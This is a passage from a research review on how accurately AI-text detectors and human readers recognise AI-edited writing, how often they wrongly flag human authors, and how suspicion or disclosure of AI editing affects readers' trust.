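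Short texts were somewhat harder to classify. With thresholds tuned separately for each genre, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Many forum comments are this short.

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors only on passages that were entirely human or entirely AI-generated, so their study did not measure how often detectors flag edited text. But they suggest that schools could allow help from tools such as Grammarly by requiring a very low false positive rate, because they expect detectors held to that limit would rarely flag assisted writing.

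In tests by Saha and Feizi and by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the originals written before language models became widespread, but it flagged many of their edited versions. A detector can be nearly perfect on unaided human writing and still flag many human drafts that contain a model's wording. Limiting false positives on unaided texts therefore does not limit how often a detector flags edited ones.

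Pangram's figures for its newer versions are lower still. *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), who all work at the company, gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% for the version released in July 2026, or about one in 24,000 human texts, and a miss rate of 0.34%. For the previous version, *Pangram 3.3*, by Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), gives a false positive rate of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry, which is over 20 times as high.

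The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. For version 3.0, Pangram reported that it classed 0.0064% of human-written essays as fully AI-generated, 0.013% as moderately AI-assisted and 0.14% as lightly AI-assisted. A teacher who acts only on the "fully AI-generated" label would wrongly suspect about one in 15,000 human-written essays, while one who acts on any sign of assistance would wrongly suspect about one in 630. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), an independent study, found the same pattern in application essays from before ChatGPT. Both Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates for their "AI" labels. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

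Outsiders have checked whether Pangram really makes so few errors on unaided text. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it flagged none of 495 human passages. A teacher reported in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* that it rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. These results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to confirm a rate as low as one in 24,000. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 495 passages, that is 0.6%, or about 150 times the company's figure. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, estimates that a test would need around 73,000 texts. (Kharisma works for eesel, which sells an AI writing tool and uses Pangram to check its own posts.)

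In the largest outside test, which came later, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from their study's control period, and it flagged two. At Pangram's own rate, we would expect about one flag, but the result is also consistent with a rate of up to roughly 0.04%. Errors seem to be very rare on ordinary web pages that people wrote unaided.

Almost none of this evidence covers light editing. The main exception is Pangram's test of its own detector on student writing edited by Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini. According to Kharisma, Pangram 4 classed 0.01% of the edited texts as fully AI-generated, compared with 0.18% for Pangram 3. These figures are directly relevant to the fear that a grammar fix will lead to an accusation of having a chatbot write the essay. But they leave out texts that received one of the "assisted" labels, which would count as flags under a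 strict rule or to a teacher who reads any label as an accusation.

Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram 4 on the 2,031 AI-edited texts in the EditLens test set, but that set mixes edits of many sizes, so it can't show how the detector handles light ones. In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* tested Pangram 4.1 on four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. The detector flagged none of the fully human documents as AI and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones. The paper scored the detector on every combination except human ideas in AI prose, which is what a heavily polished post contains.

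Detectors also have difficulty with documents that combine separate human and AI passages. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes small trials in which Pangram 4.1 classified identical sentences differently after the surrounding text changed. It also rated a 2024 article as 93% human, although the article openly quotes many passages by ChatGPT. The trials are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest caution when someone points to one highlighted sentence as proof. Pangram acknowledges that a passage can get a different result on its own than inside a longer text.

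### What share of the flags is wrong

Flag rates alone do not tell a moderator how many of the flagged posts break the rules. That also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a forum checks 1,000 posts. People wrote 600 without AI help and 300 with light editing by a model, and a model generated the other 100. The detector flags 1% of the unaided posts, 25% of the lightly edited ones and 95% of the generated ones. These rates are hypothetical.

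| Kind of post | Posts | Flag rate | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 600 | 1% | 6 | 3% |
| Lightly edited | 300 | 25% | 75 | 43% |
| Generated | 100 | 95% | 95 | 54% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 176 | 100% |

If the forum forbids any use of AI, 170 of the 176 flags (97%) are correct, but the detector misses 230 of the 400 posts that involved AI. If it allows light editing, only the 95 flags on generated posts are correct, and a moderator who removed every flagged post would delete 81 legitimate posts, or 46% of those flagged.

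In general, if *n* is the number of posts of each kind and *r* the flag rate for that kind, the share of flags that fall on generated posts is

share = *n*(generated) × *r*(generated) / total number of flags

where the total adds up *n* × *r* for all three kinds. The formula makes it easy to see which number matters most. Suppose the developer cuts the flag rate for unaided posts from 1% to practically zero, as Pangram says it has done. The total falls from 176 to 170, and under the lenient rule 44% of the flags are still wrong. The flags on lightly edited posts make up nearly all of the errors, and better results on unaided writing do nothing to reduce them.

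Flagging lightly edited posts less often greatly reduces the share of wrong flags. At 7.8%, EditLens's rate on extremely minor polishing, a detector would flag about 23 edited posts, and the share of wrong flags would fall to 24%. At 64%, Pangram 3.2's rate on refined abstracts, about two-thirds of all flags would be on edited posts, though a moderator might well not consider edits of that size light.

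The share of flags that fall on generated posts also depends on the mix of posts. In a forum where few people use AI, with 900 unaided posts, 80 lightly edited and 20 generated, the same detector would flag 48 posts, of which 19 would be generated, 20 edited and nine unaided. Both examples assume more edited posts than generated ones, which fits the finding by Chatterji and colleagues that most writing requests to ChatGPT concern text the user supplied. Nobody knows the true proportions for a typical forum.

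A figure like one in 24,000 cannot settle an individual dispute. It describes how often the software flags people who wrote unaided, but a reader of a flagged text wants to know how likely it is that its author wrote unaided. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes a prizewinning short story that Pangram flagged almost entirely and that its author says is wholly his own work. To judge that case from the flag, a reader would need to know how many of the competing entries involved AI, whether the error rate holds for literary fiction, and whether the prize's rules prohibit polishing with AI.

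### Errors across groups of writers

An average error rate can hide large differences between writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag English texts by non-native speakers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes this finding and the reply from Turnitin, which sells detection software. Turnitin reported a significant difference only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

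The usual explanation is that detectors of that generation treated text as AI-written if a language model could easily guess each next word, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and constructions.

Masrour and colleagues report that in a newer test, Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native English writers that Liang and colleagues had used. But the essays have been public since 2023, and Pangram warns that developers can easily train on published benchmarks, so this result is weaker evidence than a clean result on new texts would be. In Pangram's own data, the false positive rate for academic writing translated with Google Translate was 0.17%, but that rate is based on a single flag among 600 texts.

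*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested older and open detectors on academic writing by non-native authors. Among the texts that human editors later revised most heavily, four simple statistical methods flagged more than 99% of the unrevised versions, while two others, Binoculars and DetectLLM-LRR, flagged about 0.1%. The four methods probably use thresholds that don't suit academic prose, so their results alone don't show that detectors flag non-native authors more often than native ones. The gap between methods does show that AI detectors have no single error rate for these writers.

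The same study found that revision by human editors without AI raised the scores of one statistical method and lowered those of a detector called BiScope, but the flag rates hardly changed.

Flag rates also vary by academic field. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 74% of refined chemistry abstracts from 2023–2025 and 92% of refined theology abstracts. It flagged 2% of the original chemistry abstracts from those years and 27% of the original theology abstracts. Some writers may have used AI in the originals, so those flags are not necessarily errors. Scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, and fell with numbers and symbols. That would put writers in fields that rely on such vocabulary at a disadvantage, but the analysis pooled originals with rewrites, so it can't show that vocabulary alone raises the score of unaided work.

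There is less evidence about autistic writers. Some autistic students and academics say they were falsely accused because of their formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums on autism and 12 general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers accounted for features such as length, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words to remove the effect of length, the gap widened slightly, to 1.7% against 1.2%.

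The difference is statistically significant but small, and it was measured with software that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2, a much weaker model than those in use today. Jabarian and Imas tested an open detector trained on the same kind of data, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of their human-written passages as AI-generated. Results from this family of detectors depend on the set-up, so we can't infer from them how current commercial products treat autistic writers.

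The grouping is also rough. Anyone can post in either kind of forum, many autistic people post in the general ones, and some posts date from after ChatGPT's release. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing hid part of the true difference between the groups. They expected posts from the autism forums to be more predictable, which would have explained the flags, but on average those posts were slightly less predictable. The cause of the flags remains unknown.

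None of these comparisons between groups measured light AI editing, which could create a gap in flag rates even if a detector treated everyone's unaided writing alike. Karr and colleagues point out that people writing in a second language may rely on AI for translation and clarity. Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of a forum's non-native writers and a fifth of its native writers have a model polish their posts. With the flag rates from the 1,000-post example, 1% for unaided and 25% for lightly edited posts, the detector would flag 13% of posts by non-native writers and about 6% of posts by native writers. If the forum allows polishing, all of those flags are errors.

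## Whether readers can recognise AI editing, and what makes them suspect it

Readers can suspect AI editing without being able to recognise it, that is, to judge correctly more often than they would by guessing. Researchers can measure recognition only with texts whose history they know, so that they can check readers' judgements. To measure suspicion, they must find out what readers believe without prompting them, because a question such as "Did AI write this?" makes people consider something that might never have occurred to them.

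For the argument against AI editing, only the extra suspicion that the editing causes counts. If 30 of 100 readers suspect AI in the polished heat-pump post and 25 of another 100 suspect it in the owner's raw draft, the extra suspicion is five percentage points. In general,

extra suspicion = share who suspect the edited text − share who suspect the unedited text

Extra suspicion is the rate at which readers suspect AI texts minus the rate at which they suspect human ones. It is zero for readers who cannot recognise AI, even if they suspect everything they read. When half the texts in a test involve AI, extra suspicion equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so readers with 52% accuracy suspect the AI texts only four percentage points more often than the human ones.

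### Ordinary readers and misleading cues

The best-known finding is that people can hardly tell human and AI text apart. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reported six experiments with 4,600 people, all run before ChatGPT's release. Participants read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. Some came from real users and some from language models trained for the study. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was 51.6% when participants were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

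The participants were not guessing at random, because they agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce. They shared ideas about what AI text looks like, and most of those ideas were wrong. The researchers compared the features that made people answer "AI" with the features that set the AI texts apart:

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | In these texts it was a sign of |
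|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | a human |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | a human |
| First-person speech, family topics | a human | neither |

A separate group of people marked which texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without being asked who wrote them. A simple rule based on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time. The texts contained some usable evidence, but participants in the main experiments missed it among the misleading cues.

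Because the cues were predictable, Jakesch and colleagues could train software on the participants' judgements and use it to pick out AI texts that people would find human. New participants judged 65.7% of those texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. An author with a well-chosen AI text would therefore have drawn less suspicion than one who wrote unaided, by about 14 percentage points.

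### People who write with AI themselves

Readers who often use AI for writing are far better at recognising AI-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to read 60 non-fiction articles each. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The four freelancers who did not use AI for writing marked 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. The five who often used it for writing marked 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, without training or feedback.

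Those five people then judged four more sets of 60 articles. One set used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one used GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, and two used o1-pro, a stronger OpenAI model of the time. For the last set, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the cues described by the five people, and gave it a guide to them. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles across all five sets. All the models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same people would do today.

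Individual panel members were less reliable than the panel's vote. One of the five recognised only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid the cues, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another marked 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI. This matters for online writing because each reader judges a post alone.

The five experienced readers explained each verdict in a paragraph. Vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", came up in 53% of the explanations. Sentence structure came up in 36%, for instance the pattern "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three items. Grammar and punctuation came up in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. When the five readers mistook a human-written article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist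 had used a word such as "delve".

Russell and colleagues tested only generated articles, but we can guess from their list how readers would judge edited ones. A model changes vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation when it polishes a draft, while originality and quotations depend more on what the author had to say. In the polished heat-pump post, an experienced reader would find smooth, faultless sentences but also the November bill and the chilly bathroom. The rewritten post leaves out the bathroom and ends with "It's a small change that makes a real difference", which is close to the vaguely optimistic conclusions that the experienced readers often cited. We therefore expect them to recognise the rewritten post more often than the polished one.

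Readers' reactions to the corrected post are harder to predict. The inexperienced readers thought people were more likely than AI to write correct sentences, while the experienced ones knew that people make more mistakes. Fixing the owner's eight errors could therefore make her post look more human to inexperienced readers and less human to experienced ones.

### Specialists and newer models

Knowing a subject well doesn't make up for being unfamiliar with AI prose. In October 2026, Hack, Resnik and colleagues published *Confidence without consensus?*, a test with much newer models, though newer ones have come out since. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write an abstract for each of 15 recent urology papers, based on the paper's text. Eight urologists then read these 45 abstracts and the 15 published ones without knowing which was which.

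The urologists marked 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the published ones as AI, a difference of about 12 points. They marked 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI but only 40% of Claude's, which is close to the rate for the published abstracts. They agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. Some of the published abstracts may also have been written or edited with AI, because they date from 2025 and 2026 and the researchers used them as published. If so, the urologists' accuracy was higher than measured.

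Untrained readers sometimes do better than chance at recognising AI prose. In the 2025 paper *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters tried to tell a model's decisions in economic games from people's. They generally could not do so from the decisions alone, but when they also saw the written reasons for each decision, they did better than chance in every game but one.

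### Texts that a person wrote first

Very few researchers have tested readers on text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Hakam, Prill and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature*. They had ChatGPT and another chatbot, You.com, each rewrite five published abstracts on knee injuries "in perfect academic English". The two chatbots also wrote ten abstracts from scratch. Four researchers, none of them a native speaker of English, judged all 25.

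The five original abstracts date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, but the four readers wrongly took them for AI in 11 of 20 judgements (55%). They took the AI versions for AI in 53 of 80 judgements (66%), a difference of 11 points. The researchers pooled rewritten and generated abstracts, so the difference for editing alone is unknown, and with so few readers and originals it would be a rough figure anyway.

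Indirect evidence suggests that AI-edited text gives readers fewer clues than AI-generated text. The Boston University study of style measures, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, also tested its style classifier on human and AI-edited text. The classifier told them apart with only 69.8% accuracy, far below its result on generated text. The larger of the two EditLens models in the same test reached 93.1% on the edited texts, so many of the traces that editing leaves lie outside the study's 14 measures of style. Readers who rely mainly on style will probably miss them too.

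Tabach's April 2026 experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot beside the text box. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Then 251 judges saw pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges did not know that both writers had access to the chatbot.

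The judges picked the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. This differs significantly from chance by the usual test (*p* = 0.0002), but that test assumes the comparisons are independent, and the judges rated the same 41 texts repeatedly. A few unusually human-sounding writers in the warned group could produce the same result even if the warning had no effect.

One writer in the warned group never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose that writer's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, judges chose the warned group's texts about 52% of the time. If every text appeared equally often, roughly 1,800 comparisons would remain, and chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 7% of the time. Tabach argues that the effect is spread across the texts, since judges chose 15 of the 23 warned texts more than half the time and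 only 5 of the 18 unwarned ones.

Most of the other writers pasted the chatbot's text almost word for word, whether or not they had seen the warning. The experiment therefore mainly compares two sets of AI-written texts, so the 54% does not measure how well people recognise AI editing. The writer who worked alone was the exception, and those texts were easy to tell from the rest.

The table puts the tests on one scale. For the validation experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, it uses the ordinary AI texts, not the ones chosen to seem human.

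| Test | Readers | AI texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Extra suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Online participants | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| Russell and colleagues | Did not write with AI | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| Russell and colleagues | Often wrote with AI | 93% | 4% | 89 points |
| Hakam and colleagues | Medical researchers | 66% | 55% | 11 points |
| Hack and colleagues | Urologists | 49% | 38% | 12 points |

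Only the Hakam test includes edited texts, and every one of these readers had instructions to look for AI.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The freelancers who performed near chance rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced readers' 4.39. Among the urologists, those who felt sure were right no more often than those who didn't. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) offers the plausible explanation that most people have probably never been tested on this skill, so nothing has corrected their idea of how good they are.

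### Suspicion without a prompt

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether people think of AI on their own when they read a message, without a researcher asking who wrote it. In November 2024, the University of Michigan researchers asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had written all four versions.

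The recruitment text and instructions did not mention AI. After reading, one group learned that Alex had written the email word for word, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group received no information about who wrote it, as is usual in everyday life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence.

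The researchers did not ask people outright whether they suspected AI in Alex's email. They inferred it from the ratings. A reader who gives AI authorship a probability of *p* should rate Alex somewhere between a known human writer and a known chatbot user:

rating = (1 − *p*) × rating for a human writer + *p* × rating for a chatbot user

On a scale where 0 is the average, the ratings were 0.39 when people knew that Alex wrote the email and −0.94 when they knew that a chatbot did. People who knew that it could be either gave 0.13. Solving for *p* gives

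*p* = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

or 19.4% with the unrounded figures. Even after the researchers had raised the possibility, people treated the email as about four times as likely to come from Alex as from a chatbot.

The group that was told nothing gave Alex 0.43, slightly more than the known human writer got, so the formula estimates no suspicion. With the least favourable end of the study's 95% confidence interval, the same formula gives an average suspicion of about 6%.

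The participants believed that messages written or edited with AI were common, but they did not apply that belief to the message they were reading. In the two weeks before the study, 46% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point, and 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages: a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile. Readers who were told nothing about the source again assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer, Dolan (2026) reported in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* on the psychology news site PsyPost. Molnar wrote in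 The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than those who never used it.

The two groups had different tasks, which may explain why this last finding seems to clash with the freelancers' results. Russell and colleagues told readers that some articles came from AI and asked them to identify those articles, whereas Zhu and Molnar's readers had no reason to look. People who can recognise AI prose may still never check for it. According to Dolan, Molnar suspects that vigilance depends on the setting, with university teachers among the more vigilant, and is testing whether high stakes or bad experiences trigger it.

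The experiments used imaginary situations and only American participants, and the ratings would miss any suspicion that didn't change the reader's opinion of Alex. The later round is from mid-2025, and readers may have become warier since. But a chatbot had written every message in full, and if readers didn't think of AI then, they are unlikely to think of it when a model has only corrected the sender's commas.

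### Accusations in book reviews

Public reviews show what people write when they suspect AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, September 2026), a study by an independent researcher, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, from gardening to programming. GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each review alleged AI authorship. Dibia checked 50 by hand without seeing the scores and agreed with the model's verdict on 49.

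The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), though two of them did not mention AI. The rate was 35.1% for books on generative AI (13 of 37 reviews, all 13 about just three titles) and at most 5.7% in every other category. These percentages don't measure what share of all readers suspected AI. They cover only critical reviews that people chose to write, and Dibia collected mostly the ones that Amazon's customers had voted most helpful. Many readers may have suspected AI but not said so, or liked the book anyway.

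Two of the accused books were published in 2018 and 2019, so no chatbot can have written them. In 2025, one reviewer complained that the simple explanations in the 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". These are only two reviews, but their suspicions are certainly mistaken, and errors this certain are rare in research on suspicion outside the laboratory.

Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. In ambient suspicion, a single reviewer calls a book "AI-generated" because its prose seems dull, generic or repetitive. The reviewer is complaining about quality, and any book can receive that complaint. In corroborated suspicion, several reviewers independently accuse the same book and point to something specific, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or pictures with the faults of AI images. Eight books received two or more accusations, but only four of them also had evidence of this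 sort. Several people can share a vague impression, so their agreement alone proves little.

The main reasons that reviewers gave in the 36 usable accusations were:

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as em dashes | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as images | 4 |
| Author who seems not to exist | 3 |
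| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only two of the reasons, visible output and doubtful authors, concern how the book was produced, and they account for seven reviews. Most of the other reasons could apply to a bad book by a human. Four reviewers took poor writing as a sign of AI, the opposite of what the experienced freelancers thought.

Readers are also more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for gardening, history and self-help books. Reading about chatbots may make readers more likely to think of AI as the explanation. But books about AI may also contain more AI text, and Dibia's data can't separate the two causes.

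A writer who has a model edit a forum post is more likely to meet the ambient kind. The post has a real author and usually no telltale output, unless the writer leaves in a chatbot's introductory line by mistake. The editing might make the post sound more generic, though a light correction would hardly do so. A rewrite like the one in the heat-pump example removes the personal details and adds stock phrases, so a bored reader may correctly call it "AI".

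### Accusations on forums and writers who adapt

Much less is known about accusations on forums. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 users of sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. These users felt confident that they could recognise AI content, but the survey did not test this. The researchers also mention that moderators wrongly deleted some users' answers under new AI rules, but do not say how many.

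Some readers use "AI;DR", modelled on "too long; didn't read", to say they've given up on a text because they suspect AI was involved. The phrase began as a joke on the social network Mastodon in 2024 and spread in February 2026, when a blog post with that title reached the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Furze (2026) recounts this history in *AI;DR* and says that some writers now remove em dashes and words such as "delve", while some students keep the version history of everything they write in case they need to prove it's theirs. Furze, who sells training and advice on generative AI, gives no figures, and he says his own ability to spot AI by eye is probably no better than anyone else's.

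Jakesch and colleagues found that software can make AI texts seem more human than human ones to ordinary readers by selecting for cues that those readers associate with human writing. Experienced readers were harder to fool, and four of the five freelancers still recognised at least 87% of the articles that o1-pro had written to avoid their cues. People who write without AI might escape some false accusations from such readers by avoiding words like "delve", since vocabulary caused many of the readers' mistakes.

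In Tabach's experiment, the warned writers changed how they worked. They typically spent 11 minutes on a piece, compared with 9 for the others, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, though a few stopped using it. Their finished texts were still hard to tell apart from the others on measures such as sentence length, contractions and variety of vocabulary, but with 21 writers, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

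### Whether readers notice

The argument against AI editing assumes that readers notice it or are told about it. The evidence suggests that readers with no reason to be on guard do not notice it in ordinary messages. Zhu and Molnar's readers gave no sign of suspecting emails that a chatbot had written in full, and edited emails should give them less to notice. If trust falls only when readers find out, few senders of such messages would lose by editing. In the example that makes this assumption, more than one reader in five had to find out before the sender lost by it.

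Readers are probably better at recognising AI editing where many of them write with AI and look out for it, as on a technical forum. The freelancers' results show that such people can be very good at recognising generated articles. No one has measured how well that skill carries over to posts polished with AI, and a grammar correction may leave readers almost nothing to recognise.

On a forum, though, one reader can tell all the others. Suppose that 100 people read the polished heat-pump post and each has a 2% chance of suspecting AI and saying so in a reply. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is

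1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Anyone who opens the thread afterwards will see the accusation, even if they suspected nothing themselves. If each of 100 readers had a 1% chance of making an accusation about the owner's unedited draft, the chance of at least one accusation would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The percentages per reader are invented, and real readers influence one another, but the comparison shows why a public post is more exposed than an email. It also shows that the owner might gain little by refusing AI help, since on these numbers she would avoid only just over a quarter of the accusations.

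## How trust in an author changes when editing is unnoticed, suspected or found out

Trust in an author stays level or rises when readers don't notice AI editing, falls when they suspect it, and seems to fall furthest when someone other than the author reveals it. Suppose someone replies "this is ChatGPT" under the polished heat-pump post. People who read the post before that reply appeared judged the owner by her text alone, while those who read it afterwards have a suspicion but no proof. If the owner's brother-in-law then mentions that she runs all her posts through a chatbot, readers know she used AI.

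### When readers notice nothing

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues also studied how the writers came across to readers. Over three rounds, 2,939 British adults wrote paragraphs about political propositions with and without AI. In the main round, held in June and July 2025, 10,017 other people rated paragraphs by 1,501 writers on 29 qualities, from clarity to the writer's likely income. Nobody told these readers that AI might be involved. The models used, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, are now out of date.

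The writers came across differently on all 29 qualities when they used AI. The table shows some of the shifts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers probably would not have published the AI version.

| How the paragraph or its writer seemed | Shift with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
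| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated. With AI, the odds that a reader would place a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of being placed above a given bracket to about 84%. The odds that a reader would take a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high.

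The model shifted readers' impressions about half as much when it edited the writer's full paragraph as when it wrote one from only the writer's rating of agreement with the proposition. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model worked from the rating, 10.2 when it worked from bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to improve the full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it. Neither request limited the model to fixing grammar, so these figures don't cover posts where it only did that.

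AI raised apparent confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem hesitant. The increase was 18.3 points for writers at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence and only 2.6 points for those at the 90th.

To find out whether such impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game in June 2026. A reader sees a paragraph, receives 20p of real money and decides how much of it to give to the author. The gift triples, and the author may send some of it back. A reader who gives 10p and gets half of the resulting 30p back finishes with 25p, but if the author keeps everything, the reader has lost 10p. The size of the gift therefore shows how far the reader relies on the author's fairness. (The authors did not really decide. The researchers paid every reader 1.5 times what they had given.)

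Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average than authors who wrote unaided. The difference was 2.49p for the 200 pairs of paragraphs where the AI had altered readers' impressions most in the main round, and 0.58p, or about 3% of the stake, for the 200 pairs where it had altered them least. In a separate experiment with the same paragraphs, the AI versions changed readers' political views more than the human ones did, but only where the AI had greatly altered impressions.

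The trust game is only indirect evidence about editing, because the model wrote all its AI paragraphs from bullet points, without a draft. Models shifted impressions less when they had a full draft, so the gain for a polished text is probably nearer the lower figure. The researchers also did not assign large and small alterations at random. AI altered impressions most where the person's own writing was weakest, so part of the 2.49p may reflect how little readers gave to people who wrote weak paragraphs.

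In a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, Joos and colleagues asked 214 LinkedIn users to each rate one original post and AI-edited versions of three others, without telling them anything about AI. The edited posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval was −0.093 to 0.125, a range that includes only small gains and losses.

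That average combines kinds of editing that had different effects. Posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 points higher than those edited by the smaller Gemma model. When the model was asked to add one new idea, posts scored 0.23 points higher than when it was asked only to refine them. Participants could not know that a model had made up the idea, and they trusted the author more for it. The experiment used only six original posts, so these differences may not hold for others.

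After the ratings, the researchers asked who had written each post. Participants marked 43% of the edited posts as AI, compared with 22% of the originals. The researchers call this near chance because only 49% of all answers were right, but they counted "don't know" as wrong, and three-quarters of the posts were edited. These readers could tell the two apart to some extent once they had a reason to look, although the editing had not lowered their trust in the authors when they rated the same posts a few minutes earlier.

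Both studies used strangers as authors, whereas readers of a forum may know someone's earlier posts and notice a change of voice. Röttger and colleagues studied only British participants and political opinions, and they point out that writers with more at stake might check the AI's version more carefully. In a follow-up round, a pop-up warning about distortions did not make writers edit the text more often.

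### When readers suspect AI

The best-known experiments on suspected AI use predate ChatGPT's release by more than three years. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked American crowdworkers how much they would trust Airbnb hosts based on short profiles. People had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about who wrote them.

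In the first experiment, some participants believed that the hosts had written their own profiles. Others watched a video of a computer system generating a profile from a Facebook page and believed that the system had written all ten profiles. Both groups gave the hosts the same average trust rating, 66.64 out of 100.

In the second, participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. They rated their suspicion on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". Among hosts whom people in earlier research had found trustworthy, trust was about 2.5 points lower for each step toward "definitely AI-generated". Among those found untrustworthy, it was only about 0.8 points lower per step.

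This result could also mean that distrust leads to suspicion, since someone who finds a host off-putting may conclude that a machine wrote the profile. In the third experiment, other people picked the 15 profiles that sounded most like AI and the 15 that sounded most human from a pool of 100. The researchers then randomly told new participants either that hosts had written all the profiles or that AI had written some of them. In the first group, the AI-sounding profiles scored slightly higher than the human-sounding ones. In the groups that expected a mixture, the AI-sounding profiles lost 3.1 points relative to the human-sounding ones when the profiles had no labels, 4.4 when they had labels, and 5.0 when participants first had to rate how likely each profile was to be AI-written.

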